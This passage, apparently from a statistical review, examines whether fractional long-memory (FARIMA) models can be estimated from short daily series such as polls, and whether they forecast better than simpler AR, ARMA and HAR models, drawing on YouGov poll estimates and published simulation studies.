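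| Cycle length | FARIMA(0,d,0), d = 0.4 | AR(1), coefficient 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 to 12.5 days | 1.70 | 2.66 |
| 12.5 to 25 days | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| 25 to 50 days | 1.74 | 1.26 |
| 50 to 100 days | 1.74 | 1.07 |

As cycles get longer, power keeps rising at the same rate in the fractional series, but in the AR(1) series it levels off once cycles exceed about a month. A 100-day series has only four periodogram values in the range that could separate the two models, at cycles of 100, 50, 33 and 25 days, and chance makes each value vary by about as much as its own average.

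We can approximate the average local Whittle estimate for the AR(1) series by putting the series' theoretical power into the formula. With 100 days and the usual 15 cycles, the average estimate is about 0.36, although the true d is 0. This estimate is nearly three standard errors above zero, so most analysts would conclude that the series has long memory.

Using fewer cycles reduces the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With only the seven slowest cycles, the average estimate falls to 0.19, but the standard error rises to 0.19. An estimate of 0.19 is then compatible with anything from mild antipersistence to a d above 1/2. At this series length, no number of cycles m gives both low bias and good precision.

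Fitting an AR term and d together avoids this particular bias if the analyst includes the right terms. Analysts usually check this by testing the residuals for leftover autocorrelation, but this check is weak for a short series. Keele and colleagues cite earlier simulations, for regressions that include yesterday's value, in which such tests needed between 250 and 500 observations to have much power.

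### What the YouGov polls show

Noise instead lowers the estimate of d, as it may have done for the Basque nationalists. Nielsen and Shibaev's estimates for British parties are a good example because the record is so long. The polling company YouGov surveyed voting intentions every business day from May 2010 to the general election of May 2015. Nielsen and Shibaev converted each party's shares to log-odds and applied exact local Whittle three times, using more cycles each time.

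| Party | Polls | d, m = T^0.6 | d, m = T^0.7 | d, m = T^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 1,227 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Labour | 1,227 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Liberal Democrats | 1,227 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| UKIP | 771 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Greens | 729 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

For the three larger parties, the estimates in the first column use 71 cycles, the shortest about 17 polls long, and have a standard error of 0.059. Those in the second use 145 cycles, the shortest eight or nine polls long, and have a standard error of 0.042. Those in the third use 295 cycles, the shortest about four polls long, and have a standard error of 0.029.

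Each party's estimate of d falls as faster cycles are included, and chance is unlikely to explain this. The three estimates for a party overlap, since each includes all the cycles used in the one before. After allowing for that overlap, the Conservatives' fall of 0.14 is about 2.7 standard errors. The falls for Labour and the Liberal Democrats are larger.

Sampling error could produce this pattern. Because it is uncorrelated from day to day, it adds the same power at every frequency. The addition hardly matters at low frequencies, where opinion varies most, but it makes up much of the periodogram at high frequencies. This flattens the slope there, so an estimator that includes high frequencies gives a lower estimate of d.

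Sampling error could produce an effect of about this size. Suppose true support has d = 0.85 and a typical daily shock of half a point, and each poll has a sampling error of one point, roughly that of a simple random sample of 2,000 people. By the same kind of calculation as for the AR(1), the three estimates for 1,227 polls would average about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The actual estimates for the Conservatives are 0.79, 0.70 and 0.65. The shock size is a guess, chosen to see whether sampling error could be enough, so the match doesn't prove that sampling error caused the effect.

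The Greens have the largest fall, from 0.73 to 0.48. The lowest and highest values of every series are whole numbers, which suggests that the figures were rounded. A one-point rounding step is nearly a third of the Greens' average share of 3.4%, so rounding probably added noise on top of the sampling error.

Structural breaks, rather than noise, could also explain the difference. They strengthen the slowest cycles most, so they could have raised the estimates in the first column. In that case 0.65 would be closer to the true value than 0.79. The two explanations call for different choices of m, and we can't tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.

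Nielsen and Shibaev draw a more positive conclusion. Their daily estimates are close to those from monthly and quarterly polls, as they should be if d doesn't depend on the unit of time. ARMA coefficients do depend on it, so Nielsen and Shibaev count the agreement as evidence for fractional models. This is probably the best reason to take a d of about 0.7 seriously for daily polls. It would be a stronger reason if the daily estimates depended less on m, since Labour's alone cover nearly the whole span from 0.6 to 0.9.

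All the estimates of d are at least two standard errors below 1, though Labour's 0.88 only just meets that threshold. We can therefore reject a random walk with five years of polls. A single campaign would be too short, because with 100 polls the 95% interval for the Conservatives' 0.79 would have run from 0.54 to 1.04, which includes 1.

### Can the model absorb the noise?

A forecaster can include an MA term to account for polling noise, which otherwise makes the estimate of d too low. Noise makes an unusually high poll likely to be followed by a lower one, and a negative θ captures this pattern. However, adding the MA term reduces the precision of d as much as adding the AR term did. If θ is −0.6, the standard error of d is again 2.56/√T, or 0.26 with 100 polls, so the estimate is little better than a guess.

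Even with a long series, the estimate of d depends on the model. Nielsen and Shibaev also fitted four versions of a joint model to the three larger parties, assuming that all three share the same d. They couldn't reject that assumption.

| Extra parameter for links between parties? | Starting level estimated? | d | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.77 | 0.023 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.62 | 0.026 |
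| No | No | 0.63 | 0.013 |
| No | Yes | 0.57 | 0.015 |

The extra parameter allows the long-run relationships between the parties to have some long memory of their own. The estimates differ by up to 0.20, about eight times the largest standard error, although all four use the same 1,227 days. The standard errors assume that the model is exactly right, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing a model, which is far larger here. An analyst with a short series has less evidence for making that choice.

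### The 2016 dispute in *Political Analysis*

Political scientists have argued about whether fractional methods can be used at all on series this short. Taylor Grant and Matthew Lebo started the exchange by criticizing the general error correction model, a regression that explains the change in one series, say approval of the Supreme Court, by the change in another, say approval of Congress, and by the previous levels of both. Grant and Lebo argued that analysts using this model often find relationships that don't exist, that much political data is fractionally integrated, and that analysts should estimate d and difference their series accordingly.

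Keele and colleagues agreed that the error correction model is wrong for fractionally integrated data, but doubted that anyone could identify such data in samples of the usual size. Grant and Lebo had put the minimum for estimating d at 64 observations, but the five studies they reanalysed had between 36 and 60, too few by their own standard.

One of Grant and Lebo's simulations used 60 observations, with many of the series close to a unit root. Keele and colleagues replied that no regression does well under those conditions. They generated pairs of unrelated AR(1) series 1,000 times and counted how often a regression found a long-run effect, which should happen 5% of the time. With 100 observations, the regression found an effect in 4.7% of samples when both autoregressive coefficients were 0.5, and in 15.4% when both were 0.99. With 250 observations and coefficients of 0.99, the rate was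 still 12.0%.

In their other simulation, they generated series of 50 to 1,500 observations, with d at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.45 or 0.8 and with various AR and MA terms, and estimated d by exact maximum likelihood. They differenced the series with d = 0.8 before estimating d. They always gave the program the correct p and q, which a real analyst would not know.

With a true d of 0.2 and 100 observations, the estimates ranged from −0.18 to 0.36 when there were no AR or MA terms. They ranged from −0.46 to 0.33 with an AR coefficient of 0.6, and from −0.80 to 0.30 with an MA coefficient of 0.6. The next table shows how often the program's estimate of d was significantly different from zero when the true d was zero. The correct rate is 5%.

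| Other terms in the series | 100 observations | 250 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 9% | 13% |
| AR coefficient 0.6 | 32% | 34% | 21% |
| MA coefficient 0.6 | 16% | 34% | 12% |
| AR 0.5 and MA 0.3 | 69% | 53% | 27% |

Keele and colleagues saw this as a risk of finding fractional integration where there is none, and they urged caution and simpler models for series shorter than about 250 observations. The error rates are alarming, but many of the false findings must have been of antipersistence, because the average estimates of d were negative in every row (−0.03, −0.20, −0.23 and −0.53 at 100 observations). The error rates therefore don't show that short-memory series are usually mistaken for long-memory ones.

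Some of the error also comes from the estimator. Exact maximum likelihood subtracts the sample mean, which removes part of the slow movement from a short series and so lowers the estimate of d. Keele and colleagues acknowledge that a modified version of the likelihood has less of this bias. They didn't test local Whittle, which tends to overestimate d when there is a positive AR term, as in the AR(1) example.

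Agnar Helgason's *Fractional Integration Methods and Short Time Series* took a middle position in the exchange. He simulated related, fractionally integrated series under 32 sets of conditions and compared an error correction model with a regression on fractionally differenced data. The two methods gave similar estimates of short-run effects. For long-run effects, fractional differencing did better at every sample size when the series had no short-run dynamics. When the series had short-run dynamics, the error correction model did better below 250 observations. This fits the standard errors above, where adding one AR term made an otherwise usable estimate of d too imprecise to use.

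Justin Esarey asked whether analysts need d at all. In his simulations, a regression on current and past values, with no correction for fractional integration, gave useful estimates of immediate and long-run effects as long as the data were stationary. Most polls have d above 1/2, so they are not stationary. Lebo and Grant replied by returning to equation balance, the principle that both sides of a regression should have the same order of integration.

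Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) defended two of the studies that Grant and Lebo had criticised. They also described substantial disagreement over how useful fractional methods are for political data. *Detecting true relationships in time series data with different orders of integration* reports simulations in which choosing models to suit the observed data and testing the assumptions usually led to accurate conclusions.

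### Does a forecaster need an accurate d?

These simulations all test whether an analyst would reach the right conclusion about d or about the relationship between two series. None of them tests forecasts, which can still be useful despite errors that would invalidate a theory about voters.

Errors in the estimates of d and the AR coefficient φ tend to offset each other. In a FARIMA(1,d,0) model with φ = 0.6, the large-sample correlation between the two errors is −0.95. When the estimate of d is too low, the estimate of φ is nearly always too high, because together they have to match the same day-to-day persistence.

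An AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.6 has no long memory, so its true d is 0. A program might estimate d as −0.2, the average in Keele and colleagues' simulation with 100 observations, and offset the error with an AR coefficient of 0.8. Both estimates would be badly wrong. The table shows how much of a shock the true model and the estimated model each retain.

| Days after the shock | True model: φ = 0.6, d = 0 | Estimated model: φ = 0.8, d = −0.2 |
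|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After a scandal that moves the poll by six points, the two models would differ by at most about a third of a point, well within the sampling error of a daily poll.

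## How is a forecast computed, and how much could long memory add?

A FARIMA forecaster first puts the series on a suitable scale and estimates the mean, d and any AR or MA terms. They then predict tomorrow's value from a weighted sum of past values, and use that prediction as data to forecast the day after.

### Preparing a daily series

Analysts usually convert poll shares to log-odds before modelling them, as in Nielsen and Shibaev, so that forecasts stay between 0% and 100%. On this scale 40% becomes −0.405 and 34% becomes −0.663. A one-point change is larger on this scale when the share is small. A rise from 34% to 35% is a change of 0.04, but a rise from 1% to 2% is a change of 0.70. Rounding to whole percentages therefore adds a lot of noise to a small party's series. A share of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so the analyst must replace it with a small positive number.

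For daily counts of posts or articles, the analyst takes logarithms, first adding 1 to every count if any are zero. A zero can also mean that data collection failed, so zeros are worth checking.

Many counts drop at weekends. After taking logs, the analyst can subtract each weekday's average, or put six weekday indicators into the model and estimate their effects together with d. Stata's manual does the same with months, for mumps cases in New York. In 100 days each weekday occurs only 14 or 15 times, so the estimated effects will be rough. The analyst should estimate them using only days up to the forecast origin.

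Forecasters must also decide how to handle missing days. YouGov did not poll at weekends for most of its series, stopped over Christmas, and switched to polling every day in the last month before the 2015 election. Nielsen and Shibaev treated the polls as equally spaced, so five steps ahead means a week for most of the record but five days at the end. Another option is to keep the calendar and leave the missing days out of the likelihood, which exact maximum likelihood allows. Filling the gaps by interpolation is riskier, because it makes the series look smoother than it was and uses values from after the gap.

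### Estimating the mean, d and the AR terms

Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, set out a complete procedure that works for d on either side of 1/2:

1. Estimate d with local Whittle.
2. Apply (1 − B)^d to the series, treating everything before day 1 as zero.
3. Estimate the mean from the result and remove its effect.
4. Fit an autoregression to what remains, choosing p by AIC.
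5. Forecast that remainder, reverse the fractional differencing, and add the mean back.

The third step estimates the mean from the fading remnant of it that truncated differencing leaves in the series. It does this by regressing the differenced series on a series of 1s differenced in the same way, a method Hassler and Pohle take from Robinson.

They compared the regression with the ordinary average in simulations. With d = 0.4, no AR or MA terms and 60 observations, both methods had a typical error of 0.55 times the standard deviation of a shock. With 300 observations, the average's error was still 0.48 and the regression's was 0.44. With d = 0.6, the average's error rose from 1.13 to 1.35 as the series grew from 60 to 300 observations, while the regression's fell slightly from 0.85 to 0.80.

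Even a very long record may leave the mean uncertain. Stata's manual fits a FARIMA model to 5,405 annual growth rings of a bristlecone pine and estimates d at 0.45. The estimated mean ring width is 0.44 mm, with a standard error of 0.092 mm. An ARMA model fitted to the same rings gives a standard error of only 0.010 mm.

An error in the estimated mean harms a forecast more when the forecast gives the mean more weight. With d = 0.4 and 60 days of data, the weights on past days in a one-day-ahead forecast add up to 0.87, which leaves 0.13 for the mean. A week ahead, the mean's weight is 0.31. A typical error of 0.55 in the mean therefore adds about 0.5% to the mean squared error one day ahead and 2% a week ahead. Both percentages shrink as the series gets longer. An AR(1) forecast with a coefficient of 0.67 gives the mean a weight of 0.94 a week ahead.

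Choosing p is also difficult. Hassler and Pohle selected p by AIC and used a parametric Whittle method to estimate d and the AR terms jointly. With 60 observations and a true d of 0.4, the typical error in d was above 3, which makes the estimate worthless. They attributed this to fitting the wrong number of AR terms. A program that restricts d to a range prevents errors this large, but its estimate may fall on the boundary of that range. Local Whittle had a typical error of 0.20 on the same series, and 0.34 when the series also had an AR coefficient of 0.5. Their procedure therefore estimates d first and then chooses p.

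### Computing the forecast day by day

For a FARIMA(0,d,0) model, setting tomorrow's unknown shock to zero gives the forecast:

ŷ_(T+1) = μ − w₁(y_T − μ) − w₂(y_(T−1) − μ) − … − w_T(y₁ − μ)

The w_k are the fractional differencing weights. They are negative for d between 0 and 1, so each past value above the mean raises the forecast and each one below it lowers the forecast. With d = 0.7, the latest day's deviation from the mean is multiplied by 0.7, the previous day's by 0.105 and the one before that by 0.0455.

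Take the candidate who polled 41, 40, 42, 39 and 34% around a mean of 40%. In log-odds, the five distances from the mean are 0.042, 0, 0.083, −0.042 and −0.258. The forecast distance for day 6 is

0.7(−0.258) + 0.105(−0.042) + 0.0455(0.083) + 0.0262(0) + 0.0173(0.042) = −0.180

Adding the mean gives −0.586, which converts back to 35.8%. For day 7, the forecaster treats −0.180 as the latest observation, so it gets the weight of 0.7 and every real poll moves back one place. The result is −0.153, or 36.4%. Repeating the step gives 36.8% for the third day ahead and 37.5% for the seventh.

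If the model also has an AR term, the forecaster adds φ₁ times the latest fractionally differenced value (−0.238 here). With φ₁ = 0.2, the next-day forecast drops from 35.8% to 34.7%. A modest AR term can therefore change the next-day forecast more than a modest change in d.

The forecast is a weighted sum of past values that stops at the first day of data, and this cutoff increases the mean squared error. Godet (2007) showed in *Linear Prediction of Long-Memory Processes* that, for d between 0 and 1/2, the increase shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of days of data. With d = 0.4 and 100 days, the increase is less than half a percent. Choosing weights specifically for the available days can remove about half of it when d is above 0.3.

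Exponentiating a forecast log count gives the median forecast count, which is lower than the mean. If the forecast log count is 6.0 with a standard error of 0.5, the median is e^6 = 403 and the mean is e^(6 + 0.5²/2) = 457. The mean is higher because the distribution is skewed, with a few very large values. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, so reporting 403 will tend to give a higher RMSE. For a poll near 40%, the median and mean differ very little.

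### What current software allows

Common programs limit the values d can take, and those limits can determine the result regardless of the data. Stata's *arfima* command, for example, keeps d between −0.5 and 0.5. A separate Stata command produces the multi-step forecasts and estimates their root mean squared error.

*Statistical Analysis of Autoregressive Fractionally Integrated Moving Average Models* (2012) lists *fracdiff* and *forecast* among the R packages that handle these models. R-universe's *Fractionally Differenced ARIMA aka ARFIMA(P,d,q) Models*, the manual for *fracdiff*, gives a default search range for d of 0 to 0.5, and *forecast* uses the same default. Polls with a d of 0.7 fall outside that range, and so do their daily changes, which have a d of -0.3. An analyst who differences the polls and keeps the default will probably get an estimate near 0, which is equivalent to an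 ordinary ARIMA model with d = 1 for the original polls.

The *forecast* package chooses p and q automatically. It first estimates d assuming two AR terms, then selects p and q on the fractionally differenced series, and then re-estimates all the parameters together. If the series was log-transformed, the package returns the median as the forecast unless the user asks for the mean.

*Fractional ARIMA (and Other Long Memory) Time Series Modeling* (Veenstra and McLeod, 2025) documents R's *arfima* package, the most flexible of these programs. The package can combine one ordinary difference with a negative fractional d, add weekday regressors or a seven-day seasonal term, and compute exact forecasts and intervals from the available data. The likelihood may have several peaks, since different combinations of d, φ and θ can fit almost equally well. The package can search from several starting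 points, but by default it uses only one.

*LongMemory.jl* (Vera-Valdés, 2024) is a fast Julia package that forecasts with the truncated weights. It defines fractional series for d between −1/2 and 1/2, and its maximum likelihood routine for them estimates d and the shock variance but no AR or MA terms. Polls would again need differencing first.

### How wide should the interval be?

If the parameters are correct and the past is long enough, the forecast is wrong only because of shocks that have not happened yet. The shock on the target day counts in full, the one on the day before has faded to ψ₁, and so on. As the shocks are uncorrelated, the forecast error h days ahead has variance

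σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψ_(h−1)²)

where σ² is the variance of one shock. For d = 0.7 and seven days, the squares are 1, 0.490, 0.354, 0.287, 0.245, 0.217 and 0.196, which add up to 2.79. In a random walk every ψ is 1, so the total is 7.

| Days ahead | Variance, d = 0.4 | Variance, d = 0.7 | Variance, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ² | 1σ² | 1σ² |
| 7 | 1.38σ² | 2.79σ² | 7σ² |
| 14 | 1.47σ² | 3.83σ² | 14σ² |

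The width of a forecast interval depends on the standard error, which is the square root of the forecast error variance. At seven days the standard error is 1.67σ for d = 0.7 and 2.65σ for the random walk, so the FARIMA interval is 37% narrower. If σ is 0.05 in log-odds, or about 1.2 points for a candidate near 40%, the 95% interval for a week after the fall to 34% runs from 33.7% to 41.4% with d = 0.7, and from 28.4% to 40.0% with a random walk.

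If d is 0.7, the random walk's no-change forecast has an actual error variance of 3.35σ² at seven days, less than half of what the random-walk model implies. Its 95% interval would therefore contain the outcome more than 99% of the time. The choice of d affects the stated uncertainty much more than it affects the accuracy of the forecast.

The formula leaves out errors in the estimates of d, the mean and the other coefficients, so real FARIMA intervals should be somewhat wider. The 1.96 multiplier also assumes normally distributed shocks. For online attention, where a scandal can multiply the count in a day, these intervals will probably miss the largest movements.

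### The largest possible gain one day ahead

An AR model can imitate long memory by using enough lags. To find out how much it misses, we can use partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag k, α_k, is the correlation between today and k days ago after allowing for the days in between. For a FARIMA(0,d,0) series it has a simple form, which Inoue, in *AR and MA Representation of Partial Autocorrelation Functions, with Applications*, credits to Hosking:

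α_k = d/(k − d)

Adding lag k to an AR model multiplies its one-day error variance by 1 − α_k², where α_k is the partial autocorrelation at lag k. With d = 0.4, always predicting the mean gives an error variance of 2.070σ², where σ² is the variance of the shocks. The partial autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.4/0.6 = 0.667, so the best AR(1) has an error variance of 2.070 × (1 − 0.444) = 1.150σ². At lag 2 it is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, so the AR(2) has 1.150 × 0.9375 = 1.078σ². The factors for lags 3 to 5 are 0.976, 0.988 and 0.992, which leaves 1.032σ² for the AR(5). If the shocks are independent, no forecast from past values alone can get below σ².

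| Model | Mean squared error above the optimum | RMSE above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| AR(2) | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| AR(5) | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| AR(10) | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Inoue also gives d²/p as the excess in mean squared error at large p. For d = 0.4, this is 3.2% at five lags and 1.6% at ten, which agrees with the table. If a daily shock is 1.2 points, the best AR(5) has an RMSE 0.02 points higher than a perfect FARIMA forecast.

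The gain is even smaller at d = 0.7, where the natural competitor is an autoregression on the daily changes, which have d = −0.3. By the same calculation, the RMSE is 2.5% above the optimum for an ARIMA(1,1,0) and only 0.8% above it for an ARIMA(5,1,0). Even the no-change forecast is only 5.3% worse than the best possible one.

### How an error in d uses up the gain

All these figures assume that the FARIMA forecaster knows the true d. If the estimate of d is off by δ, the mean squared error is multiplied by roughly 1 + 1.64δ². With 100 days of data, the local Whittle estimate has a standard error of about 0.13. If the true d is 0.4, an estimate one standard error too low (0.27) raises the mean squared error by 3.6%, and one that is one standard error too high (0.53) raises it by 2.4%. An ordinary estimation error can therefore cancel the whole 3.2% advantage over the AR(5).

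The AR forecaster also has to estimate its coefficients, and as a rule of thumb each one adds about 1/T to the mean squared error. An AR(5) fitted to 100 days therefore has an error about a further 5% higher. Estimating d alone by maximum likelihood would add only about 1%. A FARIMA(0,d,0) model could therefore forecast better because it has fewer parameters to estimate, provided that the series needs no AR or MA terms. If it needs several, most of that advantage disappears.

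Hassler and Pohle propose fixing d at 0.5 instead of estimating it, and letting the AR terms adapt. When the true d is 0.4, this raises forecast error by 1.4% even without AR terms, which is less than the increase from a typical error in estimating d from 100 days. When the true d is 0.7, the increase is 9.9% without AR terms but 3.0% with the best single AR term. The AR coefficient must still be estimated, but that is much easier than estimating d and φ together.

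### Why the gain may grow over a week

A stationary model's forecasts are no better than predicting the mean once their error variance reaches the variance of the series. Godet showed that the error variance approaches this limit exponentially fast for ARMA models but slowly, as a power of the forecast horizon, for long-memory models. In a true AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.67, today's value explains 45% of tomorrow's variance but only 0.4% of the variance a week ahead. In a FARIMA series with d = 0.4, the past explains 52% of tomorrow's variance and still explains 34% a week ahead.

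An AR model that forecasts tomorrow well may therefore miss much of what is predictable about next week. The table repeats the comparison for a seven-day horizon, again with all parameters known. Each AR model uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs, as the FARIMA model does.

| True d | Competing forecast | RMSE above the optimum, 1 day | RMSE above the optimum, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | AR(1) | 7.2% | 20% |
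| 0.4 | AR(2) | 3.8% | 13% |
| 0.4 | AR(5) | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | No change | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.7 | ARIMA(1,1,0) | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.7 | ARIMA(5,1,0) | 0.8% | 4.2% |

Part of the AR(1)'s 20% excess error arises because the model feeds its own forecasts back in. Over seven days this raises its coefficient to the seventh power, so today's value gets almost no weight. A forecaster could instead regress the value seven days ahead directly on today's value. With d = 0.4, the best coefficient for that regression is 0.45, and the excess error falls to 9%. A simple model fitted to the forecast horizon can therefore capture much of the benefit of long memory without estimating d.

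Errors in d also reduce accuracy more as the horizon grows. A FARIMA(0,d,0) model with d set to 1 produces the no-change forecast. If the true d is 0.7, this mistake raises RMSE by 5.3% at one day and 9.5% at seven.

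## Does FARIMA beat simpler models over short horizons in general?

Forecasters have tested FARIMA mainly on simulated series, inflation and stock-market volatility. It usually forecasts one step ahead about as well as a good short-memory model. Over the next week or two it can be a few percent more accurate, but a poor estimate of d can make it less accurate than the simpler model.

### Early simulations with a true FARIMA series

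In a forecasting simulation, researchers generate a series from a known model, hide the last few values and compare how well different models predict them. Several early studies found that simpler models did about as well as FARIMA even when the series came from a FARIMA model, which should favour FARIMA.

Ray (1993), in *Modeling Long-Memory Processes for Optimal Long-Range Prediction*, compared the forecast error of an AR model fitted to a FARIMA(0,d,0) series with that of the true model, with d either known or estimated. She found that AR models could be useful even for long-range forecasts, provided the forecaster considered the horizon when choosing the number of lags.

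Crato and Ray (1996), in *Model selection and forecasting of long-range dependent processes*, ran a large simulation that also covered the choice of p and q. They compared three estimation methods and three automatic selection criteria, and found that simple ARMA models generally gave competitive forecasts. FARIMA seemed justified to them only when a series was long and strongly persistent. According to Hassler and Pohle, both studies attributed FARIMA's disappointing results to the difficulty of estimating d and selecting a model.

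Brodsky and Hurvich (1999), in *Multi-step forecasting for long-memory processes*, simulated small samples and fitted an ARMA(1,1) separately for each horizon, choosing the coefficients that minimised the errors at that horizon instead of the one-step errors. This gave the short-memory model some help, but Hassler and Pohle report that the long-memory models still forecast better. By contrast, Man (2003) found that an ARMA(2,2) compared favourably with a fractional model for short-term forecasts of fractional series, according to Vera-Valdés (2018) in *Nonfractional Memory*.

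### How an ARMA model imitates long memory

A short-memory model only has to match how a shock fades over the days that matter for the forecast. Basak, Chan and Palma (2001), in *The Approximation of Long-Memory Processes by an ARMA Model*, derived formulas for approximating a long-memory series with an ARMA(1,1) and for how the approximation affects squared error.

An ARMA(1,1) series with an AR coefficient of 0.9 and an MA coefficient of −0.55 retains 35% of a shock after one day, 19% after a week and 9% after two weeks. A FARIMA(0,d,0) series with d = 0.4 retains 40%, 14% and 9%. The two differ greatly only much later, such as after 100 days, when the FARIMA series retains 3% of the shock and the ARMA series almost none. When this ARMA model is used to forecast the FARIMA series one day ahead, its RMSE is about 2% above the minimum possible.

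A high d also doesn't guarantee that the series is predictable far ahead. *Do long-memory models have long memory?* (2000) found that large positive AR coefficients lengthened the horizon over which a FARIMA series is predictable, while negative ones offset much of the memory that d produced. An MA term could also shorten the horizon substantially.

This finding applies to noisy polls because they tend to need a negative MA coefficient. With d = 0.4, past values explain 52% of the variance one day ahead and 34% a week ahead. Adding an MA coefficient of −0.3 reduces these shares to 30% and 24%.

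### Long memory from other sources

In a 2020 study, Vera-Valdés tested whether FARIMA still forecasts well when something other than fractional integration produces the long memory. The study used true fractional series, averages of many AR(1) series, and series from the error duration model, which William Parke proposed in 1999. In that model, each shock keeps its full effect for a random time and then vanishes, a little like a news story that stays on the front pages for an unpredictable number of days. The series has long memory if the probability that a shock survives k periods falls in proportion to k^(2d−2).

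Each simulated series had 1,000 observations. The competing models included AR models with 22 and 50 lags and the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which forecasters often use for stock-market volatility. HAR predicts tomorrow's value from today's value, the average of the last five days and the average of the last 22. It therefore uses a month of data but has only three weights and a constant to estimate.

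The table shows how much each competitor's average RMSE exceeded that of a FARIMA(0,d,0) model with an estimated d. The theoretical d was 0.4. The ten-step figures are averages over the first ten steps, and the one-step figures are equivalent to mean absolute errors.

| Competitor | Fractional, 1 step | Fractional, 10 steps | Aggregated, 1 step | Aggregated, 10 steps | Error duration, 1 step | Error duration, 10 steps |
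|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| ARMA(2,1) | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| HAR | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| AR(22) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| AR(50) | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| No change | 19.3% | 23.1% | 12.8% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 23.7% |

FARIMA forecast more accurately than every other model in the table, whatever the source of the long memory, but its errors were never more than 1% smaller than those of ARMA(2,1) and HAR. For a poll with a typical error of 1.2 points, a 1% difference is about 0.01 points. FARIMA's advantage grew with d and, over the ARMA models, at horizons of 30 steps or more. The ranking of the models at one and five steps varied widely between individual series, so Vera-Valdés considers short-memory models a reasonable choice at those horizons.

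The choice of ARMA model may explain why Brodsky and Hurvich favoured long memory and Man did not. On the fractional series, adding one AR term reduced the ARMA model's disadvantage in ten-step forecasts from 2.0% to 0.8%.

In a 2017 preprint of the same study, Vera-Valdés was less favourable to FARIMA, concluding that high-order AR models gave similar or better forecasts at short horizons. That conclusion relied on the model confidence set, which repeatedly discards the worst model until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. For fractional series with d = 0.3 and an AR coefficient of 0.2, the no-change forecast survived most often five steps ahead (21% of series), followed by AR(50) at 14%, ARMA(1,1) at 13% and FARIMA(0,d,0) at 11%.

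These percentages are a misleading measure of accuracy. They add up to 100% across the 15 models, so nearly every series must have had a single survivor, and similar models split the wins. The five versions of FARIMA together won 20%. The no-change forecast won most often but had the highest average error, because it does well when the series changes little and badly otherwise. By average error, a version of FARIMA was best at every horizon in the preprint too.

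### Why the AR term can matter more than d

Vera-Valdés's 2018 paper calculated one-step forecast errors for aggregated series with different mixes of individuals. The mixes all had a theoretical d of 0.4 but differed in how many individuals had shocks whose effects faded almost immediately, which the first parameter of the Beta distribution controls. The next table compares the RMSE of three models with that of an AR(20).

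| First Beta parameter | AR(1) | FARIMA(0,d,0) | FARIMA(1,d,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (many forget at once) | +5.5% | +1.3% | +0.1% |
| 0.9 | +3.4% | +5.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 (few forget at once) | +1.9% | +12.5% | +0.5% |

When few individuals forget quickly, the series has strong short-run persistence that FARIMA(0,d,0) can't reproduce. Even an AR(1) forecasts better than FARIMA(0,d,0) in this case. With one AR term added, FARIMA forecasts as well as the AR(20) and uses far fewer coefficients.

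The calculation fixes d at its theoretical value. In practice, an estimate of d would probably rise to absorb some of the short-run persistence, so FARIMA(0,d,0) would lose by less than in the table. The preprint's simulations did estimate d, and FARIMA(0,d,0) still lost in one case. On error duration series with d = 0.3, its average error five steps ahead was higher than that of every competitor except the no-change forecast. FARIMA(1,d,1) was narrowly the best.

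### What happens with only 60 observations?

Vera-Valdés used long series to limit estimation error. Few of the studies cover series shorter than 250 observations, and the most detailed results come from Hassler and Pohle. They simulated series of 60, 300 and 1,500 observations with d = 0.4 or 0.7, and forecast them 1, 3 and 12 steps ahead.

Hassler and Pohle ran two versions of their FARIMA procedure, one that estimated d with local Whittle and one that fixed it at 0.5. They compared both versions with an ordinary AR model, an ARIMA(p,1,0) and exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values whose weights shrink by the same proportion with each day further back, and its simplest version is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,1,1).

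The table gives each method's RMSE relative to FARIMA with d fixed at 0.5, for series of 60 observations. A negative number means a more accurate forecast. The local Whittle estimates use T^0.65 cycles, where T is the number of observations.

| True d | True AR coefficient | Steps ahead | FARIMA, d estimated | AR | ARIMA(p,1,0) | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 1 | −1.3% | +2.4% | +5.7% | −1.3% |
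| 0.4 | None | 12 | +0.7% | +4.5% | +13.2% | +10.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.8% | +1.1% | +2.8% | −1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | +3.9% | +3.4% | +15.2% | +15.2% |
| 0.7 | None | 1 | −0.9% | +2.9% | +3.0% | −2.9% |
| 0.7 | None | 12 | −1.0% | +9.9% | +2.5% | +1.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | +2.1% | +4.7% | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 12 | +3.8% | +9.2% | +4.4% | +7.8% |

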